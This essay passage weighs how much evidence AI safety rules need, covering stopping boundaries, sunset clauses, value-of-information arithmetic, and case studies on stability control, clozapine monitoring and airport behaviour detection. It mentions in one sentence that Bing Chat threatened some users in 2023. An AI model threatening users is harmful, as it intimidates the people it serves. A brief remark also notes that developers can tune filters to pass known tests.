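A developer that runs a trial of a new filter has good reason to check the results before the end, but stopping as soon as a result is significant makes a false positive more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, provided the evaluator looks at the results only once. If she looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%, and if she keeps looking indefinitely, she is certain to get a false positive eventually.

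The chance of a false positive after five looks is lower than the 23% for five separate trials, because each look includes the data from the previous one. But each extra look still raises that chance, because a lucky streak could cross the threshold at that look.

Medical researchers have the same problem, because they can't ethically continue a trial for years if the drug is clearly saving or killing people. They therefore check the results early and demand stronger evidence when they do. A stopping boundary specifies how strong the evidence must be at each look. The table gives two standard boundaries for five looks, both of which keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed the first in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed the second in 1979.

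| Look | Significance level required (Pocock) | Significance level required (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial stops early only if the result is overwhelming, and the final test is almost as easy to pass as if there had been no earlier tests. Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to pass the final test. A developer might prefer Pocock's for a filter that costs little and may prevent serious harm, because the filter could be introduced to everyone sooner.

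The boundary for harm needn't be as strict as the one for benefit. If a new safeguard seems to make a model more dangerous, the developer may reasonably withdraw it on weaker evidence than introducing it would require. The developer should still write down both boundaries before the trial starts.

These corrections work only if people report every time they check the results. Someone who checks a dashboard every morning but reports only the day the result is significant has not corrected for the earlier checks. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the results look good.

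### Effects that shrink at scale

A measure that did well in a pilot often does less well when everybody gets it. *RCTs to Scale*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), compares two sets of randomised trials of nudges, such as reminder letters and simpler forms. Academics had published one set in journals, and government "nudge units" in the United States had run the other, usually on far more people. The average effect was much smaller in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication, which matters more when trials are small, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

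A calculation shows how selective publication can do this. Suppose a nudge truly raises the share of people who respond by 2 percentage points, and many small trials each estimate this effect with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate must be at least 3.9 points to be statistically significant. About 17% of the trials will reach that by luck, and their estimates will average about 5 points. If journals publish only those trials, readers will think the nudge is two and a half times as effective as it is. If the trials were large enough to have a standard error of half a point, nearly all would be significant and their estimates would average almost exactly 2 points.

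In that example, the first estimates were too high, and the effect itself doesn't shrink. A company that tries ten safeguards in small pilots and scales up the one with the best score can likewise expect it to score lower at scale than in its pilot.

Sometimes the effect really does shrink at scale. The people who run a pilot are often unusually keen, and the organisations that volunteer may have the fewest problems to begin with. Safeguards also face attackers, who have little reason to study a filter that covers 1% of accounts when they can use one of the other 99%. Once the filter covers every account, they have to find a way through it.

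A measure's effect can also grow as more companies adopt it. A user banned by one developer can go to a competitor, but he has fewer places to go if all developers share information about the people they ban. A pilot with one company would therefore underestimate the measure's potential effect across the industry.

Scaling in stages and measuring again at each one is therefore safer. A developer could extend a filter from 1% of accounts to 10%, then to half, and continue only while the effect stays above a level it chose beforehand. If the filter is worth using only when it prevents at least 15% of frauds, a small pilot that found 20% is a good reason to try the next stage but not to build the filter into every product. Where a delay could allow severe harm, it may be better to introduce the measure everywhere at once and accept a less certain estimate of its effect.

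### Review clauses, sunset clauses and planned adaptation

Legislatures can write part of a decision rule into law. A review clause requires officials to evaluate the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. The EU's AI Act has several such clauses. A sunset clause ends the law on a certain date unless the legislature renews it.

The choice between a review clause and a sunset clause matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which will be common for AI. If legislators can't agree on what to do, a law with a sunset clause ends, while one with a review clause continues. A sunset clause suits a measure that would do serious damage if it stayed in force after it was no longer needed, such as an emergency power to shut down AI services. It is a poor fit for protection against rare catastrophes, because several years without a catastrophe would be little evidence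 of whether the protection worked, and the law could lapse just as the danger grew.

Critics of sunset clauses point out that each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to weaken or end the law. The companies it restricts know what it costs them and will lobby at every renewal, while most of the people it protects don't know it exists. Legislators may also renew a law routinely without reading the evaluation, in which case the expiry date has no effect.

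Another objection to expiry clauses is that they create uncertainty. A company may put off building an expensive monitoring system if the law that requires it could expire in two years. Evaluators could then find poor compliance and no effect, and the legislature could let the law lapse, even though the expiry clause helped to cause the failure. A longer term makes this less likely, as does an evaluation well before the expiry date, so that companies learn early whether the law is likely to continue.

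Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, describe a more ambitious approach called planned adaptation, in which a regulator commits itself to revising its rules as knowledge improves and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. They found it uncommon in American environmental, health and safety regulation. A review clause alone doesn't provide for producing knowledge, and if nobody collects data during a law's first three years, the reviewers will have little evidence to work with.

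The Reactor Oversight Process is fairly close to this ideal. The NRC has revised the manual chapter that contains the action matrix more than 25 times since 2000, and it regularly rates its own work. For 2025 it used 17 measures and rated 12 green, two yellow and three red (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*). One of the red measures was whether inspectors had completed their routine inspections. The NRC blamed a government shutdown for all three red ratings and expects them to improve. But it had suspended part of its self-assessment for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report to the commissioners, because Congress had required a similar review.

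Fixed review dates may come too late for AI, since a new generation of models can arrive within months. A law could instead require a review whenever a specified event occurs, such as a serious incident or a model reaching a set score on a dangerous task. The legislature could set the goal and let an agency adjust the technical limits.

An agency that can tighten limits without a vote can also loosen them without one, including under political pressure. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its oversight process to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and the 2026 changes are partly a response to it. The staff's paper on the action matrix nevertheless lists the arguments for and against each change, so outsiders can check in a few years which of the predicted drawbacks occurred.

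## How much evidence to require

A sunset clause puts the burden of proof on a law's supporters, while a review clause puts it on the law's critics. The side with the burden usually loses when there is little evidence, and there is very little for most measures against AI risk. People therefore argue about how much evidence to require for adopting, keeping or ending a measure, and who should have to provide it.

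### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, partly because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Another cause, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that researchers can't reliably predict or explain what a model will do.

Laws that apply only above a set amount of training compute show the risk of acting early. Developers have since improved their models by using more compute when the models answer questions, which such a limit does not count. A model below the limit can therefore be more capable than the drafters expected.

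Developers have sometimes added safeguards before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. In 2025, several of them released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave the dilemma unresolved. It is most severe if governments cannot affect how quickly evidence arrives. Much of the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about whether rules can make evidence arrive sooner.

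### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

People who call for evidence-based policy mostly object to expensive commitments that rest on forecasts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who argued when he vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who want a high standard of evidence about a risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

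On this view, the risk that matters is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. A 2023 RAND study, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that help from a language model did not make plans for biological attacks more viable than internet access alone did. That result suggests that costly limits on the models of the time would have prevented few such attacks. But the study can't show whether today's far more capable models add to the danger.

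Supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to act while evidence is still being gathered, by encouraging testing before release, making companies publish more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also favour defences that would be useful even without AI, such as more secure software. They suggest agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

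Casper and colleagues support most of these steps but distrust the demand for a high standard of evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. A high standard therefore favours the companies that hold the data and have the most to lose from regulation. Tobacco companies exploited the demand for such a standard for years, and S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

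Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. Some have since disclosed such ties in print. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it does not justify postponing a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

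They list 15 rules and institutions of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. California's SB 53 has since added several at state level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers agree on, also asks policymakers to set up developer reporting that generates evidence.

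### Rules that have to earn their renewal

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing may be the best option. If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier want each law to expire unless it can "earn renewal with evidence" that it reduces risk. Research on whether such sunset clauses work is mixed, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, and several American states have repealed theirs.

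They would also use "sunrise clauses", which delay a law's start until the agency has the staff and methods to enforce it. They argue that without this delay, companies file audits and disclosures that no official can assess, which gives only the appearance of oversight. New York City's law on hiring software supports this point, since its enforcers missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found in the same published audits.

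This also seriously challenges Casper and colleagues' claim that the downside of registering models is "practically negligible". Dickinson and Frazier point to the environmental impact statements that American law requires, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each. The GAO found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. A registration form is much cheaper, but an independent risk assessment may not be, so process rules need evaluation too.

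Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the general principles that courts already apply to negligence, defective products and defamation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that these principles work for any technology, whereas legislators who write special rules have to guess how it will develop. Lawsuits also reveal facts about what went wrong.

However, a court usually hears about a harm only after it has happened, and the injured person has to show who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues note that this can be difficult with AI, because the developer, the company that builds an app and the user may all share responsibility. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from creating evidence, and some will prefer not to document dangers unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote a legal warning that an engineer's email about a design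 fault could later help to convict the company in the eyes of a jury.

The opposite default puts the burden of proof on developers. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, describes a precautionary approach that would restrict the most advanced models until developers adequately prove them safe. Nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behaviour, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban on those models. Similarly, requiring regulators to prove every future harm before acting would prevent any regulation.

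### What a study is worth

An invented example shows when it pays to gather more evidence. A measure costs 4 and, if it works, averts harm worth 10 (in millions of dollars, say). There is an even chance that it works. Keeping it without further study yields 1 on average. A perfect study beforehand would let the officials keep the measure only if it works, which raises the average to 3:

$$\text{without a study: } 0.5 \times 10 - 4 = 1$$

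$$\text{with a perfect study: } 0.5 \times (10 - 4) + 0.5 \times 0 = 3$$

The study is therefore worth up to 2. If it costs more, the officials do better to keep the measure and accept the risk that it is useless.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, it is worth only 1. At 60% it is worth nothing, because it can't improve the decision. Even after a bad result, the measure would still have a 40% chance of working, and at 40% keeping it breaks even.

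That 40% is also the lowest chance of working that justifies the measure. Officials who insisted on 95% certainty would reject a measure that was 90% likely to work, and lose 5 on average. A reporting duty that cost 0.5 and could avert the same harm would need only a 5% chance of working. Casper and colleagues are therefore right to ask for less evidence before adopting cheap rules. But if the duty turned out to cost 4, as Dickinson and Frazier would warn, it too would need a 40% chance.

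### When the harm is a rare disaster

The same arithmetic is much less helpful when the harm is a disaster that would cost 1,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Suppose a measure costs 4 a year and again has an even chance of working, which here means preventing the disaster. A working measure still averts 10 a year on average, and keeping the measure still yields a net 1 a year on average. A perfect study would still be worth 2 a year, but nobody can carry it out by waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

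Ten years without a disaster are certain if the measure works and 90% likely if it doesn't. They raise the chance that it works from 50% to only 52.5%:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.99^{10}} = 0.525$$

It would take about 293 quiet years to become 95% sure. A good record over a short period can even do harm by making people complacent. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. By the formula for clean test runs, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

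The estimate of the danger is just as hard to check. In this example, the measure pays for itself only if the annual chance of disaster is above 0.8%. At 0.5%, it loses 1.5 a year, and AI is too new for anyone to tell 0.5% from 1% using historical records. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists quoted by Casper and colleagues, conclude that such estimates are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them.

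That is a fair warning against false precision, especially since anyone who wants the measure can justify it by raising the estimated loss from 1,000 to 10,000. But it is a weak reason to reject the measure, because officials who do so are acting as if the chance were below 0.8%, and they have no past data for that either.

### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

A study that finds no statistically significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a fraud filter is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 15% of frauds. One evaluation estimates that it prevents 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% increase in fraud to a 40% reduction. Another estimates 1%, with an interval from a 3% increase to a 5% reduction.

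Neither result is statistically significant, but only the narrower interval is a good reason to drop the filter, because it excludes a 15% reduction. The wider one is compatible with both an excellent filter and one that makes fraud worse. Reporting both as "no effect" hides this difference. Tobacco companies used this confusion when they presented inconclusive studies as reasons to doubt that smoking was dangerous.

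A red team's clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the team was likely to find any serious flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has such a flaw. If a team that would find it 90% of the time reports nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

### What can stand in for outcomes

If disasters are too rare to show whether a measure works, evaluators can test each link of its results chain. For a filter against biological misuse, they might check whether it stops skilled attackers, whether the people it stops can get the same help from another model, and whether they needed that help at all. Such tests are better at exposing a useless measure than at confirming a good one, because one broken link is enough to defeat the filter, but even if every tested link holds, the chain can still fail at a step nobody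 thought of.

Tracking near misses can greatly shorten the wait for evidence. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and there are 200 near misses for every disaster, or about two a year. If a working measure would also prevent the near misses, two years without any would raise the probability that the measure works from 50% to 98%. This holds only if near misses have the same causes as the disaster and someone reliably detects them.

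Experts have to estimate whatever remains. Engineers can combine the experts' estimates in a probabilistic risk assessment, which carries the uncertainty about each step through to the result. Researchers have adapted this method to advanced AI. A break-even figure makes the experts' task easier. In the example above, they only have to judge whether the annual chance of disaster is above 0.8%. They needn't agree on whether it is 1% or 3%, because the measure is worth keeping in either case.

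Such judgements need outside review, but Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### Harms and rules that are hard to undo

Some mistakes in AI are permanent, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. Dickinson and Frazier reply that bad laws last too, because companies build their business around them and some come to profit from them. Their example is a California rule on furniture flammability that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it by using flame retardants, and people understood only later how these chemicals harm health.

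Whether a measure can be undone may matter more than whether it works. Suppose the measure from the first example runs for up to five years. It costs 4 a year and, if it works, averts 10 a year. A study that shows for certain whether it works takes one year. The table gives the average total for each choice, excluding the cost of the study.

| Choice | If officials can drop the measure | If they can never drop it |
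|---|---|---|
| Adopt it without a study | 5 | 5 |
| Study it for a year, then adopt it if it works | 12 | 12 |
| Adopt it now and study it in the first year | 13 | 5 |

If officials can drop a measure later, they should adopt it at once and study it while it runs. Otherwise they should wait, because a study can't change their decision once they are committed. Much of the disagreement between Casper and colleagues and Dickinson and Frazier is about whether officials can drop an AI law after adopting it.

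The case for waiting has two weaknesses, though. Often nobody can study a measure until it is in force, as with an audit law before any employer has commissioned an audit, so a year of waiting may teach officials very little. The case also depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime. If a working measure would avert more than 24 a year instead of 10, adopting it immediately is better even if nobody can ever remove it. A lasting rule may therefore be the smaller risk when the possible harm is very large and permanent.

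American experience suggests that a rule's legal form strongly affects how long it lasts. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after the Biden administration issued it. It also replaced the rules on federal agencies' own use of AI after about a year, although Ho and colleagues note that it kept much of the required testing and monitoring. Statutes are harder to change because a legislature has to vote again. A government unsure about a measure can often start with a pilot, an agency rule or a condition in its own contracts.

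Dickinson describes how American rulemaking has grown so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating old rules, and he presents this "ossification" as an argument for restraint. But an agency that needs years to change a rule may also need years to write one, so a government that waits for clear evidence may be unable to act on it in time.

The burden of proof should depend on a measure's cost, how hard it is to reverse, and who holds the evidence. Opponents of a cheap reporting duty with a review date should have to show that it does more harm than good. Supporters of a broad, expensive restriction that will be hard to repeal should have to make a strong case that it will work. A company that wants to take a step it can't reverse, such as releasing the weights of a model that may be dangerous, should have to produce evidence that the step is acceptably safe. The company has the model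 and the test results, and everyone else would have to live with the consequences.

Governments can also make waiting less dangerous. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding over-regulation for now while building the ability to regulate much more powerful systems later. They expect some policies to reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Building the ability to regulate will take years, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* announcement, so governments have to start before the systems exist. Hiring and training inspectors too early wastes some salaries, but starting too late may leave a government with clear evidence of a danger and nobody able to act on it.

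## Scaling, changing and dropping measures in road safety, medicine and aviation security

American agencies have had to decide what to do with safety measures based on good, mixed and very poor evidence. They made an anti-skid system compulsory in cars, stopped requiring a blood count to be reported before pharmacies could dispense a psychiatric drug, and disbanded a force of airport officers who watched passengers for signs of bad intentions. Each decision took between nine and 14 years.

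### Electronic stability control

When a driver takes a bend too fast or swerves suddenly, the car can spin or slide straight on. It often then leaves the road, hits a kerb or ditch, and rolls over. Over 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupants killed in the United States in 2004 died in rollovers, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007).

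NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, first tried to reduce rollovers by informing buyers. In 2001 it added rollover resistance to its published safety ratings, and manufacturers responded by making sport utility vehicles (SUVs) wider and more stable. The SUVs' rollover rate fell, but changing their shape could reduce rollovers only so far because many buyers still wanted tall vehicles that could carry a lot.

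Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to bring a car back on course when a computer detects that the car is no longer going where the driver is steering. BMW first offered the system on some of its 1998 models, and by the 2006 model year manufacturers were fitting it to about 29% of new light vehicles. Because they introduced it gradually and voluntarily, researchers could compare cars with and without it.

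NHTSA estimated from such comparisons that stability control would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs. It also estimated that the system would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. In 2005, Congress had ordered the government to issue a rule to reduce rollovers by April 2009. NHTSA issued the rule in April 2007, and nearly all new light vehicles had to comply by September 2011.

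### How the comparison worked

*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014), an evaluation for NHTSA, compared the same car models in up to three model years before and three after they got the system. Cars with stability control could have fewer rollovers simply because fewer of those cars are on the road, so Kahane also counted fatal crashes that the system could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

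| Passenger cars in fatal crashes | Control crashes | Rollovers | Rollovers per 100 control crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stability control | 1,437 | 353 | 24.6 |
| With stability control | 986 | 98 | 9.9 |

At the old rate, the cars with stability control would have had about 242 rollovers:

$$986 \times \frac{353}{1437} \approx 242$$

They had 98, or 59.5% fewer (95% confidence interval: 49% to 68%). For light trucks, which include SUVs, vans and pickups, the reduction was 74%.

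Kahane left 19 of the 54 light truck models out of the rollover comparison because they got stability control in the same year as rollover curtains, airbags that protect people when a vehicle rolls over. He couldn't have told which device saved the occupants. He also found that stability control had no significant effect on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, as one would expect, since the driver usually hasn't lost control in those cases. A large drop in these collisions would have suggested that something else had made the newer cars safer.

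Earlier estimates were less reliable. In 2011 NHTSA estimated that stability control prevented 47% of cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects. Kahane considered this figure implausibly high and probably due to a lack of data. With more data and a slightly broader category of crashes, he found a reduction of 31%. The early studies also mostly covered luxury cars and expensive SUVs, because manufacturers fitted the system to those first.

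The most recent evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), includes non-fatal crashes. It used police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and found that the system reduced the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7%. The confidence interval is wide, from 16% to 67%, partly because about half of the vehicles had to be left out for lack of a police-recorded speed. But even a 16% reduction would prevent many crashes, and every NHTSA evaluation has found a significant reduction in rollovers.

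### What the rule added

These percentages measure the effect of the technology. The effect of making it compulsory is smaller, because many cars would have had it anyway. Webb states that the 2025 study evaluated stability control in general rather than the federal standard.

When NHTSA wrote the rule, manufacturers already planned to fit the system to 71% of new vehicles by the 2011 model year. The agency therefore credited the rule only with the increase from 71% to 100%, or 1,547 to 2,534 lives saved a year, which is between a quarter and 30% of the total. This estimate could be too low, since manufacturers knew that Congress had ordered a rule and may have planned for it. It could also be too high if competition would have pushed the share well above 71% without a rule.

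NHTSA also had to write the standard before it could fully test compliance. It had no practical, repeatable test for understeer, when a car slides straight on instead of turning, and expected that developing one would take several years. The agency required manufacturers to install the equipment that existing systems used to correct understeer, rather than delay the rule or leave understeer out, and added a driving test for other aspects of performance. It also thought manufacturers could probably find a way to pass any single test without installing a real stability control system.

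AI regulators face a similar problem, since a developer can train a filter to pass a known test. Like NHTSA, they could require both a type of safeguard and a test result. But the equipment NHTSA required was already standard across the industry, whereas the best design for an AI safeguard may change within a year. A rule that named today's design could keep developers from adopting a better one.

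### Blood counts for clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. The Medical Letter (2025) says it is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic and has reduced the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, and patients can die of the resulting infections.

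Regular blood tests can detect the shortage early enough for a doctor to pause or stop the treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved clozapine in 1989, and at first each manufacturer ran its own safety programme. In September 2015 the agency approved a single programme for all versions of the drug, as FDA's *Information on Clozapine* explains. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and the doctor had to report the patient's blood count before the pharmacy could dispense the drug.

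The programme combined a blood test with a requirement to report the result. The test protects the patient because the doctor can act on the result. The report protects the patient only if it leads to a test or a decision that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Requiring it can also do harm, since a patient with a healthy blood count might go without the drug because someone failed to file the result.

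At a public hearing in November 2024, patients and caregivers told the FDA's expert advisers that the programme sometimes made it harder to get clozapine. FDA (2025) cites this testimony in explaining its decision, but gives no estimate of how many people went without treatment or for how long. The testimony is good evidence that the problem existed but weak evidence of its size, because people who had trouble getting the drug had more reason to speak.

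### Why the FDA ended the programme

After changing the programme in July 2021, the FDA had three studies under way, which it expected to finish within a year. In its re-evaluation, it examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors knew more about it, and how far they monitored their patients' blood. It used published research, reports of side effects, and new studies with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own Sentinel system. Together the data covered 20 years and several kinds of healthcare provider.

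The danger remained. It was greatest in the first months of treatment but never fell to zero, and frequent blood tests were still necessary. But in the FDA's judgement, doctors appeared to understand the risk more widely than in 1989, and medical training and hospital systems had made safe use of clozapine more routine. The expert advisers generally agreed that testing should continue, but concluded that the programme's training and paperwork were no longer necessary.

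In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS programme. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) attributes the announcement to a long advocacy campaign. The programme formally ended on 13 June. The FDA kept its most prominent warning on the label and added a new guide for patients. It still recommends the same schedule of blood tests, but doctors decide whether to follow it and pharmacists no longer check.

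The danger is that some doctors will test less often. Doctors had a strong reason to order the test when pharmacies could not dispense the drug without a reported count, so good testing under that rule is weak evidence of what they will do without it. Better knowledge should help, but a doctor can know that a test is important and still forget to order it.

An invented example shows what the FDA would need to know to compare the harms. Suppose the reporting rule leads 5,000 more patients a year to be tested on time, and each would otherwise have an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from an infection. The rule then prevents five deaths a year. Suppose also that clozapine lowers the annual risk of suicide by 5 in 1,000 for each person who would take it without the rule. If the rule keeps 1,000 such people off the drug, it causes five deaths a year, and the two effects cancel out. If it keeps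 3,000 off, it causes 15 deaths, and if it keeps 200 off, it causes one. The decision can therefore depend on how many people the rule keeps off clozapine, and the FDA's notice offers only testimony about that number.

The agency can still find out whether it was right by using the same health records to check how many patients miss their tests. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug-safety newsletter, expects the change to make clozapine easier to prescribe, so the agency should track the rate of neutropenia per patient as well as the total number of cases. The FDA's notice doesn't specify how many missed tests or extra infections would lead the agency to restore the programme.

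### Watching passengers for signs of bad intentions

In 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began testing a programme meant to identify people who might attack an aircraft. Behaviour detection officers watched the queue and gave passengers points for showing any of 94 listed signs of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points went through a pat-down, a bag search and a conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the passenger scored even more points or if they found something such as a forged document.

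The TSA tried the programme at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, only to see whether it was practical to run. In the 2007 fiscal year it introduced the programme at 42 airports without first establishing that the signs identified dangerous people. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and cost about $200 million a year.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised the programme's lack of scientific validation in 2010. By 2013, when the GAO published *Aviation Security*, the programme had cost about $900 million. *Aviation Security* reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of deception. On average, people who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In experiments, liars moved their hands and feet less, though many people expect the opposite.

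The officers also applied the list inconsistently. Of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Over two years, some officers made no referrals while others made as many as 26 per 160 hours of work. This was an implementation failure, which better training might have reduced. But if the theory is wrong and the signs don't reveal bad intentions, training officers to recognise them consistently won't help.

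Officers also faced complaints that they chose passengers by race or appearance. Five of the 25 said this happened at their airport, though the GAO did not verify their claims. At Newark, investigators found no formal quota for referrals, but many officers believed that more referrals led to promotion. The TSA fired a manager there over profiling.

### The study that seemed to show it worked

In 2011 the TSA's parent department, Homeland Security, published a validation study that compared passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour with passengers picked at random. The programme was between 4 and 52 times better than random selection at finding "high-risk" passengers, depending on which outcome the researchers counted, such as a forged document or an arrest.

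The GAO found that officers didn't treat the two groups alike, which weakens this result. Officers knew how each passenger had been chosen, so they may have searched the random group less carefully. The points system also skewed the comparison in the programme's favour. Suppose an officer calls the police when a passenger reaches six points. A passenger picked for behaviour might start the search with four points and a randomly chosen one with none. If each gets two more during the search, the officer calls the police only for the first, so only that passenger can be arrested.

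The random selection also had problems. Managers at each airport decided when and where to do it. Three summer months supplied 61% of the random sample, compared with 33% of the other group. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as seven, and stopped the seventh passenger. The study's contractor didn't visit some airports to check the procedure until the last weeks.

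Because of these faults, the comparison couldn't show whether the programme worked. The agency nevertheless used the study to support an analysis of the value of its officers, and a related analysis recommended hiring the equivalent of 584 more at a cost of about $42 million a year.

### Why arrests revealed so little

At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They called the police about 8,700 times, and 365 of those calls led to an arrest, for reasons including outstanding warrants, drugs and undeclared cash. In a 2008 report for the Defense Department, cited by the GAO, the JASON Program Office warned that catching smugglers or people wanted by the police doesn't show that a method can identify terrorists.

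The number of terrorists among the passengers was unknown and may have been zero, in which case a perfect programme and a useless one would both have caught none. Even if there were a few, the results would be hard to interpret. In two years, about 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at airports with the programme. Suppose ten of them were attackers, and officers were good enough to catch nine while wrongly stopping only one in 10,000 other passengers. They would stop about 130,000 innocent people, or more than 14,000 for each attacker they caught. After the first 10,000 stops, there would still be about an even chance that they had caught no attackers.

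Attackers can also adapt to the programme by practising staying calm or choosing one of the many airports that have no such officers. If the programme deters them entirely, it has worked, but there are no arrests to show that it did. When officers did pass on a suspicious case, other agencies rarely, if ever, told the TSA what their investigations had found, so the TSA could hardly have learned from any successes it had.

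### How the programme ended

Homeland Security rejected the GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It argued that the auditors had made statistical errors and overlooked unpublished research, and that experiments on lying did not apply well to airports. It said the programme looked for fear and stress and didn't try to identify liars or terrorists as such. It also warned that removing one layer of security could weaken the others.

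The objection about experiments has some force, because a volunteer who tells a lie in a laboratory has much less to fear than someone carrying a bomb. But the auditors had included studies of high-stakes situations, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and had read the unpublished research the department gave them. The TSA's strategic plan also stated that the programme must find people who intended to do harm. Nobody could say how much the programme added to the other layers of security, because the TSA had no measurements comparing it with physical screening.

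In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA submitted its report that August and later cut its list from 94 signs to 36. It gave the auditors 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for particular signs, and those three covered eight of the 36 signs.

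The TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer, but it kept the shorter list of signs. The GAO later recorded that the agency had moved about 2,660 screeners and $196 million to ordinary checkpoints, where passenger numbers were growing. TSA officials said the auditors' recommendation was one of several reasons for reducing the number of behaviour detection officers.

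The cut to behaviour detection was justified because the same people could staff checkpoints, even though nobody had shown that watching passengers had no effect. The TSA had data on how well checkpoint screening worked, according to the GAO, but none for behaviour detection or its armed air marshals. A tester can carry a dummy weapon through a scanner and record whether the screener finds it. Testing behaviour detection is much harder because an actor would have to show the fear of a real attacker.

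### What made a verdict possible

The evidence was clearest for stability control, as much because of the hazard as because of the researchers' skill.

| | Stability control | Clozapine reporting | Behaviour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could researchers count the harm? | Yes, with over 10,000 rollover deaths a year | Yes, with 20 years of health data | No |
| What could they compare? | The same models with and without the system | The risk and doctors' knowledge in 1989 and later | Passengers chosen by behaviour and at random, but treated differently |
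| Does the hazard adapt to the measure? | No | No | Yes |
| Who decided? | NHTSA, after an order from Congress | The FDA, after a meeting of expert advisers | The TSA, after pressure from Congress |
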